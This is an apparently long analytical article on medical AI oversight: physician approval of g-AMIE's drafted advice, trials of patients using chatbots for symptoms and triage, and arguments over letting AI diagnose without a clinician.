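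Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers did consistently correct one kind of error, where the note didn't match the conversation. g-AMIE made such errors at a rate of 12.5%, compared with 21% and 14.3% for the human groups. In one note, it left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then used the absence of that pain to argue against an inflamed gallbladder. Reviewers can find these errors by checking the transcript, so this fits the earlier evidence that people catch what they can easily check.

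So the trial provides no evidence that a physician's approval makes g-AMIE's diagnoses more accurate. The argument for approval has to be that it prevents rare, dangerous mistakes, and 60 scenarios are too few to measure that. A mistake that affects one patient in 100 would more likely than not be absent from all 60.

### A patient who may be bleeding

Vedadi and colleagues print all three interviews with one fictional patient, a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain who has a peptic ulcer. g-AMIE asked about her meals, medicines, weight and family history. When it asked at the end whether it had missed anything, she said her vomit had twice looked like coffee grounds, which it hadn't asked about. That is a sign of bleeding in the stomach or nearby. g-AMIE replied that this could be significant, asked whether she had other questions, and told her to expect instructions by email.

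When the nurse practitioner asked her directly about blood in her vomit or stools, she mentioned the coffee grounds and said her stools had sometimes been black and tarry, another sign of bleeding. g-AMIE had asked about changes in her bowel movements, but its closing summary does not include black stools.

g-AMIE's open question at the end was therefore a valuable safeguard. It depended on the patient speaking up, however, and the researchers had instructed the actors to raise concerns. A real patient might think the coffee grounds were something she ate.

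The reviewing physician improved the draft, which already proposed an urgent endoscopy (an examination of the stomach with a camera), by adding that the patient should go straight to hospital if the vomiting returned, especially with blood, severe pain or fever. But the physician could not add anything about the black stools, because nobody had asked about them in enough detail for her answer to appear on the screen. The message also told her to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, but did not mention the ibuprofen she had said she took for headaches, which can cause ulcers and make them bleed. The nurse practitioner's plan did tell her to avoid that class of drugs.

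The ibuprofen was in the transcript, so a careful reader could have caught it. But such reading is demanding, and people vary in how well they do it. In *CARE* (2026), a small study of AI-written medical summaries, three clinicians working without assistance looked for important content that the summaries had left out. Even with the source documents and about 11 minutes spent on each summary, they found only 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. A question the model never asked is even harder to notice, because no document contains the answer.

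The wait is the more serious problem in this case. The woman left the chat with a possible bleed and nothing to act on until an email arrived. Telling her to go to hospital would probably have counted as individual advice under the trial's definition, so the rule that protects patients from a wrong diagnosis also delays urgent instructions like this one.

Across the trial, g-AMIE and the human groups did not often escalate cases unnecessarily, but all of them sometimes failed to escalate when they should have. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants were slightly better than g-AMIE at escalating when needed. Reviewers added escalations to drafts from all three groups, which is a benefit of review, although it comes late.

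A clinic could reduce the danger without giving up approval. The model could give every patient the same list of symptoms that require an ambulance, which is general information rather than individual advice. Software could also move cases with specific warning signs to the front of the physician's queue. This would cause some false alarms, as would a standing permission to send patients to hospital, and for both someone would have to test whether the model recognises the signs. The reviewers wanted more than two buttons, and asked for ways to telephone the patient, schedule tests and call an ambulance.

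### How much time review takes

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in the earlier *Nature* study spent on a full text consultation. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different physicians and scenarios. Consulting by text is also slow, so the time saved over a telephone call or an ordinary visit could be much smaller.

The 40% saving also leaves out the patients whom the reviewer sends for a follow-up. If each of the four in the trial then needed a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third, and one physician could handle about one and a half times as many patients as before. That would help a crowded clinic, but it is far below the model's nearly unlimited capacity to interview patients.

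g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the human ones, and physicians took slightly longer to review them. They complained most about the history, which often came as one dense paragraph, and wanted bullet points. Length alone may not be the trouble. In a simulated study of a different history-taking chatbot, Ananda Rao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PCP-Bot*, found that clinicians rated longer summaries as more useful, though these summaries were concise to begin with. Stutz and Harris suggest that g-AMIE's wordiness helped it in the interview, where actors rated its empathy highly, so a sensible design might keep the conversation generous and make the note short.

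The physician's limited time also determines how long patients wait. Suppose that finished interviews reach one physician at random times and that a review takes eight minutes on average, so the physician can complete 7.5 an hour. (These numbers are invented.) In the simplest model of such a queue, the average wait before a review begins is:

(cases arriving per hour ÷ reviews possible per hour) ÷ (reviews possible per hour − cases arriving per hour)

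- With six cases an hour, patients wait 32 minutes on average.
- With seven cases an hour, they wait almost two hours.
- With seven cases an hour and reviews cut to six minutes, they wait 14 minutes.

Adding one case an hour more than triples the wait, and shortening each review by two minutes removes most of that wait. A physician with a growing queue of worried patients therefore has a strong, well-meant reason to read less carefully.

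### When approval becomes routine

Approval takes time because the physician must read carefully. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed little (the mean modification rate was 8.3%). Yet the review took as long as before, because they were responsible for the whole report and had to verify all of it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) makes a similar point about drafted replies to patient portal messages, based on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians.

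g-AMIE has an advantage over these drafting tools because it also does the interview, so a physician could save time and still read everything. But that saving is limited, and a clinic that wants more will have to get it from the reading. The approval rate would hardly reveal the change. Reviewers in the trial sent 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages after working through them in detail, and a physician who sent everything unread would have a rate of 100%.

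The Polish endoscopy study raised the worry that doctors lose skills they stop practising. Under asynchronous oversight, the skill most at risk is interviewing, which teaches doctors to notice when a question has not been asked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which makes a similar argument about supervising AI agents in general, recommends measuring the quality of oversight. A clinic could do this by inserting a few drafts with known errors into the queue and counting how many the physicians catch, provided it stops those drafts from reaching patients.

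As another response, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes concentrating review on rare, unusual or urgent cases and on those where the model's answer changes from one run to the next. Under asynchronous oversight a physician would still have to approve the rest, so these criteria would determine how thoroughly the physician reads each case. This is more promising than asking physicians to be equally vigilant in every case, but it relies on the software recognising unusual cases, and the case of the woman with the ulcer would have looked routine until her last answer.

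g-AMIE's screen shows the model's assessment beside the transcript from the start, which invites automation bias. Hiding it until the physician had written down a first impression would be an easy change to the software, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* favours that order. But it would use up some of the time saved, and given the disappointing trials of answering first, it deserves a test before anyone makes it compulsory.

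### Related services and later trials

Several services put a clinician closer to the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues describe K Health, an American virtual clinic where a chatbot conducts the first interview and a clinician reads the result before speaking to the patient. The clinician can then ask questions the chatbot missed. Alan, a telehealth platform, assigned a general practitioner to every conversation with its chatbot Mo. The doctor had to rate each reply within 15 minutes and could take over at any time, and the service excluded high-risk conversations. This shortens the dangerous wait for review, but the number of doctors on duty limits how many patients the service can handle, a constraint that asynchronous review was meant to loosen.

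Counsel Health's *Clinician Cockpit* presents Google's AMIE experiments as validating the company's own approach. But a trial with actors can't establish that a commercial service is safe for real patients, particularly when the service uses a different model and different staff. Pennic (2026), in *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI*, reports that the American company Akido has expanded its clinical AI across 100 clinics and other services that reach a million patients. A patient count doesn't show how long physicians spend on each case or how often they change the advice, which are the figures that matter at that scale.

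*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* describes a Boston clinic where AMIE interviewed real patients under live supervision. Some primary care physicians there said that reading AMIE's summary outside their usual preparation time was inefficient because they ended up reviewing the same patient more than once. A health service would need to set aside time for approvals instead of adding them to a full day.

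A randomised study of AI in virtual care across the United States may provide a larger test. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it with the healthcare provider Included Health in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. They list asynchronous oversight among the research that led to the study, but they do not say whether physicians in it will approve advice in this way. Palepu and Schaekermann describe the study as ongoing.

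## What happens when patients use a model with no clinician

Millions of people already ask chatbots about their health with no clinician involved. *Solidarity or Segregation?*, an article on health disparities in the United States, cites a January 2026 report by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to the report, more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, and seven in ten of these conversations happen outside clinic hours. Rural American communities send about 600,000 health messages to ChatGPT a week. The article also cites a study of more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly one in five involved personal symptoms or medical conditions, and these were more common in the evening and at night.

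OpenAI's counts include questions about insurance and can't show how many people acted on a diagnosis. But the hours when people send messages suggest that they often turn to a chatbot when no doctor is available. Most of them use general chatbots, which aren't designed to take a history the way AMIE does, so most of the evidence on unsupervised use is about general chatbots.

### Why a written case is an easier test

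If the woman with chest tightness asks a chatbot what to do, she has to mention that the tightness now comes on at rest, or the chatbot has to ask. The chatbot then has to draw the right conclusion, and she has to find the answer in the reply, understand it, and act on it.

A written case tests only the chatbot's conclusion, because the case supplies the facts and nobody has to follow the advice. If patients give enough information in 70% of conversations, the chatbot is right in 95% of those, and patients follow correct advice 70% of the time, then only 47% of conversations end with a patient following correct advice (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.70). These numbers are invented, but they show how a chatbot that scores 95% on written cases could help fewer than half of its users.

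*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the untested first stage, in which patients put their problem into words, the "preformulation gap". Companies that cite scores on prepared cases to support a product for patients are implicitly claiming that the product can also handle this stage.

### A randomised trial with the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the whole sequence with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They preregistered the trial's design and analysis plan.

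Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering in each scenario. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions that led them to choose it.

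The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

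| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions in the participant's answer, on average (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

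In every chatbot group, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which works out to roughly 47% of answers if the chatbot users named one about a third of the time. Participants chose the right level of care in about 43% of cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group on this measure.

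The gap between the models' 95% and the participants' 34% is probably somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists had an advantage, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer because both groups were ordinary people filling in the same form.

The models were also poor at choosing the level of care, even when given all the facts. They averaged 56.3%, so perfect communication would have raised the participants' score by only about 13 percentage points. The models' errors were a bigger problem than the conversation for this decision, which matters most to a patient's safety.

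### Where the information was lost

For diagnosis, much of the drop in accuracy came after the model had given a useful answer. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when working alone and in about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants named one in at most about 35% of their final answers.

Part of the reason is that participants had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants then wrote down, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than picking from the suggestions at random.

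Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which made the model less likely to mention other causes.

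Two participants described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second person left out an important detail, but a doctor would have asked about it, and the symptoms they did report were alarming enough to warrant emergency care.

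The models also made errors. One gave a participant part of an American telephone number and then the Australian emergency number. In two conversations, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. Some participants did get a model back on track after a mistake.

The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, which is a cheap and common way to test medical chatbots. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the real participants' rates. The simulated patients' scores on a scenario hardly predicted how real participants would score on it. The actors in AMIE's trials are more realistic than a simulated patient, but they know their parts well, and a frightened patient may be much less forthcoming.

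### Would a better model have helped?

None of the participants was ill. Each received £2.25, and none could answer a question about the pain unless the scenario covered it. Real patients have more to tell and a better reason to try hard. They may also be frightened or confused, and they don't have a page listing their symptoms. Role-playing could therefore have made the results worse or better than they would be in real use. It does not easily explain why the chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming conditions, because the control group was role-playing too.

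The age of the models is a more serious objection. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and none of the three models had been set up to take a medical history. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since addressed some of the concerns. Bean and colleagues agree that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but doubt this would necessarily help real users. A stronger model could improve on the 56.3% score for level of care. It could also ask better questions and give one clear recommendation, so the user would have less to sort out.

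Interviewing the patient seems to help when information is missing. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, tested 21 language models and found that they were improving on complete cases but still did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was scarce. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that, like AMIE, chooses follow-up questions to distinguish between its candidate diagnoses. On incomplete cases, the system made about 48% fewer diagnostic errors than a model that answered immediately.

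Less evidence exists on whether patients make better use of the answer. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) covers 802 American adults who used the Google Health app. Some talked to an agent that asked about their situation, explained relevant health information and helped them write a ranked list of questions for their clinician. Others talked to a chatbot that ran on the same model with minimal instructions. Clinicians who didn't know which system each conversation came from rated the agent's conversations higher, and its users reported being 16.8% better prepared for their visit.

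Since the model was the same, the structured conversation must have made the difference, so a company could improve a health chatbot considerably without waiting for a stronger model. But these users were preparing to see a clinician, who could correct a mistake. The clinicians' ratings were also not significantly correlated with the users' own, so a patient's satisfaction is a poor guide to the conversation's medical quality.

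A study by Cotte and colleagues comes closer to measuring what people do next. According to Xi's (2026) summary on the website *2 Minute Medicine*, people who used a dedicated AI symptom checker became less uncertain and sought more appropriate care. This result may not apply to general chatbots. The Boston clinic study of AMIE also involved real patients, but under live supervision.

### Advice to wait in an emergency

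The most dangerous mistake an unsupervised chatbot can make is under-triage, advising someone to wait when they need urgent care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested for this mistake in ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool from OpenAI, and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Two days after the tool launched on 7 January 2026, they began entering 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The tool had to choose one of four lettered options, from "monitor at home" to "go to the ER now".

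ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency responses, or 51.6%, always by advising a visit to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This figure, which news reports widely repeated, comes from only two illnesses. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin, accounted for the other five. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. So it seems to recognise textbook emergencies but can underestimate an illness that is still getting worse.

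It also recommended more care than needed in 64.8% of cases that patients could have managed at home, mostly by suggesting a routine appointment and never by sending them to an emergency department. The rate was 95.3% for cases without test results or vital signs. These cases are probably closer to ordinary use, since most people at home have no laboratory results to type in.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a suicide helpline. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained no test results and in none when it included normal ones. Across the cases in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the banner appeared at similar rates for patients who had a method in mind (16 of 96 responses) and those who didn't (25 of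 128). These counts don't clearly support the researchers' description of the banner as less reliable in the more dangerous cases. The inconsistency is still worrying, because normal test results don't make someone with suicidal thoughts safe.

OpenAI's main objection, according to Michigan Public, was that the test did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT. The prompts told ChatGPT Health to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much this matters. They gave the original cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and varied the wording and the form of the answer. For the same four emergency cases, the under-triage rates were:

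| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Like a patient's message | Free text | 50.0% |
| Like a patient's message | Letter only | 20.8% |

The free-text answers were less alarming than the 50% figure. Every under-triaged answer to the patient-style messages was classed as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the models had typically advised being seen the same day. With ketoacidosis, for instance, they told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once and go to an emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. A physician who reviewed 23 of the answers rated 20 as safe and disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. One physician's opinion of such a small sample can't establish that the advice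 is safe in general.

The objection about format is therefore largely right, and 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But 60% of the free-text answers in the replication made going to hospital depend on something the patient had to check or report. A clinician on the telephone can wait for the result and then give a clear instruction, while a patient alone has to take the measurement, interpret it and act. Bean's participants often failed to use correct information from a chatbot. *CARE-Bench* (2026) argues that for vague symptoms, a few targeted questions and a brief warning may work better than a long answer that mixes self-care with emergency advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want researchers to test whole conversations, with the patient's replies scripted in advance.

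Later free-text tests still found under-triage. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to three chatbots for *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026). Fifty of the questions described emergencies. Respiratory physicians found under-triage in 4 of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to these (8%), 8 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's (16%) and 11 of Grok 4.1's (22%). *Large language models for late-life depression* reported under-triage rates across all questions of 10.0% for ChatGPT, 15.6% for Gemini and 22.2% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

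These counts are small, and the questions and single replies don't reproduce a real conversation. Still, the choice of chatbot seems to matter a lot, and even the best one sometimes told people to wait when they shouldn't. When Xiao and colleagues asked each question twice, ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers 94.0% of the time and Grok 4.1 did so 84.7% of the time, so two people with the same symptoms could get different advice.

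OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). That is a weak defence against a finding about urgency, because one of the tool's stated purposes is to recommend how urgently users should follow up with a clinician. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers advise people to seek care directly for worsening or worrying symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, but don't tell them to give up such tools.

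### When there is no doctor to ask

If a patient can see a doctor tomorrow, a chatbot's mistakes should be compared with a doctor's. A patient who can't may otherwise rely on a web search, a relative or nothing at all. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Michigan Public that the advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. People who argue for wider access often start from this view. It is plausible, but it is an expert's judgement and not a trial result.

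In Bean's trial, the control group did as well as the chatbot users at choosing a level of care and better at naming conditions. For someone in Britain with internet access and a common complaint, the chatbots of 2024 were therefore no improvement on ordinary resources such as web search. The result may not hold for a rare disease that is hard to search for, or where people have no equivalent of the NHS website. No group in the trial had to decide without any source of information, so the trial can't test Wachter's claim about having nothing to consult.

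Whether a chatbot helps in an emergency depends on what people would have done without it. Suppose 1,000 people have an emergency at home, a chatbot correctly tells 850 of them to go to hospital, and everyone follows its advice (these numbers are also invented). If only 600 would have gone without the chatbot, 250 more people reach hospital. If 950 would have gone, 100 fewer do. The same chatbot can therefore save lives where people tend to wait too long, but cause deaths where most would have sought help promptly.

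Bean's participants tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, with or without a chatbot, so a good chatbot could help. But the chatbots of 2024 did not clearly make them more cautious. If people accept reassurance more readily than a warning, because staying at home is easier and cheaper, a chatbot would have to recognise more emergencies for its correct warnings to offset its false reassurance.

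Advice to see a doctor is also less useful to a person who can't get to one. Some cases in the ChatGPT Health study mentioned a lack of insurance, transport or time off work, and this had no significant effect on the urgency of the model's advice. That is medically sensible, since an asthma attack is no milder in someone without insurance. But such a patient also needs to know where to get affordable care tonight and what to do on the way, and a correct rating on a four-point urgency scale doesn't include either.

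## The case for letting a model diagnose alone, and the replies

Wachter's "better than nothing" argument for unsupervised chatbots applies to people who can't get to a doctor. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, goes further and argues that patients who do have a doctor may soon be better off with the model alone. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania; Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist; and Khosla's son Neal, who runs a virtual primary care company.

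### The argument and its premises

Emanuel and colleagues reviewed the studies of AI in medicine published since January 2024. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models already match or beat physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
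2. The gap will probably widen, because models are improving quickly and doctors who rely on them may lose skill.
3. Once a model alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, it is also better than the two together, because the doctor will spoil more correct answers than they rescue wrong ones.

According to Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". This forecast excludes surgery, childbirth and other physical work, as well as radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

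Without the third premise, the argument would only support giving doctors a better assistant. The main evidence for that premise is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding AI improved results when people were better at the task, but adding people worsened results when the AI was better. Emanuel and colleagues also cite the 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% and physicians using it scored 76%. Similarly, Medical Economics notes that by 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of humans and computers at chess.

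A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. This is weaker support for letting a model diagnose alone than it looks, because the teams could have done equally well, in which case keeping the doctor costs money but does no harm.

The reasoning behind the third premise is simple arithmetic. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors of their own. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

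model's error rate × share of errors the doctor corrects > model's accuracy × share of correct answers the doctor spoils

Whether a doctor should review a model's diagnoses depends partly on how accurate the model is. Suppose a doctor reviews diagnoses for 10,000 patients, correcting half of the model's errors and changing one in 1,000 of its correct answers to a wrong one (these figures are invented, apart from Emanuel's 99.9%). If the model is right 99.9% of the time, it makes 10 errors. The doctor removes 5 and adds about 10, so the patients are worse off. If the model is right 90% of the time, it makes 1,000 errors. The doctor removes 500 and adds 9, so the patients are better off.

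So the argument gets stronger as models improve, and at some level of accuracy it would be right. It is harder to say how close models are to that level in ordinary practice, but no model came anywhere near 99.9% accuracy in the standalone studies described below.

### The authors' interests and their choice of evidence

Vinod Khosla invested early in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai Health, which Neal Khosla runs. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with a healthcare portfolio, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. All three could gain if regulators stopped requiring a clinician.

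Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who finds the essay's thesis plausible, replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the essay, but its authors' interests are still a good reason to examine how they selected and compared their evidence.

They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. This is reasonable for judging standalone accuracy, since newer models are better. But the 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% and assisted physicians scored 76% used a model that is just as outdated, and the software for combining doctors and models has improved too. On the same six cases, that 16-point gap fell to between 2 and 5 points in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

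One of their most striking comparisons also overstates the model's advantage. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, against 15.9% for 20 internal medicine physicians on 302 of them. These physicians appear to be the ones in the trial by McDuff and colleagues, tested before they could look anything up. With a search engine, they put the correct diagnosis first in 24.3% of cases. That is the fairer figure to compare with o3's, and the gap is still very large.

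The essay does cite a 2023 randomised trial in real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. The trial had only 16 patients in each group. Adjusting one drug towards a target is also a much narrower task than diagnosis, and each blood sugar reading shows whether the last decision was right. Letting an AI act alone is probably most defensible for tasks like this, where the patient's measurements quickly reveal a mistake.

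### Emergency patients, on paper

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models, which date from late 2024. Five used written cases, and the sixth used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The first author, Peter Brodeur, also led the Boston clinic study of AMIE mentioned earlier.

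For each patient, o1 and two experienced physicians listed possible diagnoses at three points, using only the information recorded by then. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from the AI. The table gives the share of patients for whom each list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it, with the number of patients in brackets.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
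|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| First evaluation by a doctor | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available and a quick decision mattered most. At admission, it diagnosed two more patients correctly than the better physician.

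These patients were real, which makes this better evidence than most. But the two physicians were reading about the patients instead of treating them, so they couldn't hear someone struggling for breath or ask another question. The model couldn't either, which made the comparison fair, but a doctor in the department would have had more information than the physicians or the model. The staff had also collected and typed up every fact in the record. The experiment therefore tests how well o1 interprets information that clinicians have gathered, and doesn't show that it could have gathered the information itself.

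Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They point out that emergency doctors often need to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and that an exact diagnosis can wait. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur also warned that a model could name the right disease and still propose unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm. The grading did not measure unnecessary testing, which was AMIE's main fault in the 2024 heart study.

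Two of the other experiments have opposite implications for autonomy. In one, the researchers gave o1-preview the five management cases from the trial by Goh and colleagues. Its median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4, 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with ordinary references. Assisted physicians had roughly matched GPT-4, but the newer model scored far higher than they did, as Emanuel and colleagues predict. However, the physicians' scores came from the earlier trial, so nobody knows how they would have done using o1-preview.

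In the other experiment, which used teaching cases, the model's written reasoning earned full marks in 78 of 80 responses, against 28 of 80 for senior physicians. The experiment also measured the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses listed at triage, the dangerous ones that a doctor must consider from the start. The model listed a median of 92% of these, but this was not significantly better than senior physicians, junior physicians or GPT-4. Only 18 cases counted towards this measure, so a real advantage could have gone undetected.

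The researchers titled their 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. They dropped "superhuman" from the published title, and they call for prospective trials in both versions.

### An agent that orders its own tests

A common reply to such results is that models do well only when they are given a complete case. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested an agent called MIRA that has to assemble the case itself. It works inside an isolated copy of a hospital's record system, with tools that give it more than 85,000 options. It interviews the patient by chat, requests examination findings and orders tests, then makes a diagnosis and can prescribe drugs, schedule surgery or admit the patient.

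The cases were 574 emergency records from MIMIC-IV, a research database of real hospital patients. Each patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a clot in the lung. A second language model played the patient and answered only from the history in the record. MIRA's diagnosis matched the discharge diagnosis in 88.9% of cases, from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia.

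On 311 of the cases, physicians used the same software and questioned the same simulated patient. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, four board-certified physicians 78.1%, and a group of two board-certified physicians and four trainees 71.1%. MIRA asked for physical examination findings in 97.1% of cases, compared with 87.8% for the board-certified physicians.

This is progress, because an earlier study using the same database had concluded that language models were too unreliable to manage complex cases alone. But MIRA's simulated patient was unusually good at answering questions. When the researchers reworded a question, its answer stayed the same 99.4% of the time. It could also recite a history that a clinician had already taken from a real person, whereas the people in the trial by Bean and colleagues often left out important information.

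The physicians could not look at the patient and had to work in unfamiliar software. Because every patient had one of eight illnesses, neither side had to recognise a rare disease or send a healthy person home, so we can learn almost nothing about false alarms from the results. Despite the paper's title, Ferber and colleagues suggest that MIRA might serve as a decision-support partner for physicians, and they call for prospective studies of its safety.

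### Hard puzzles and repeat visits

Emanuel and colleagues cite results from Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which coordinates several AI agents to make a diagnosis. On 56 difficult written cases, within a budget of $8,000, it reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, and its tests cost 19.1% less per case.

A fourfold lead means the physicians solved at most a quarter of the cases. They had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, all of which a doctor would normally use on a case this hard. In the trial by McDuff and colleagues, looking things up added about 8 points, so access to references probably wouldn't have closed the gap. But the study compares the system with doctors working from memory, while in practice it would replace doctors who have these resources.

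The cost result may matter more, because AMIE's unnecessary tests were a strong argument against letting it work alone. MAI-DxO suggests that a system that must account for each test's price can order fewer of them. The MAI-DxO study involved no patients, so we don't know whether ordering fewer tests would sometimes be dangerous.

*Nature* published a study of AMIE alongside the one on MIRA. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* highlights AMIE's ability to handle patients over several consultations. Actors played 100 patients who returned for further visits, and specialists compared AMIE's plans with those of 21 primary care physicians. The specialists judged AMIE's management reasoning to be at least as good as the physicians', and its choices of tests and treatments more precise. The physicians again had to consult by text chat,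 so they couldn't see or examine the patients.

Repeat visits could make it safer for a model to diagnose alone, because a wrong diagnosis can come to light at a later visit. However, a study that uses actors as patients can't test this properly. An actor's illness follows the script regardless of the treatment plan, so a bad plan never makes the patient worse.

### From a higher score to removing the clinician

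Even if all these scores are accurate, a health service that wanted to remove the clinician would still need to know that patients do as well when the model treats them. Southwick reports Eric Topol's objection that the studies weren't real-world medicine, so the claim "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that few studies took place in real clinics. He blames the lack of rules about regulation, liability and payment, because nobody can run an autonomous service to study without them.

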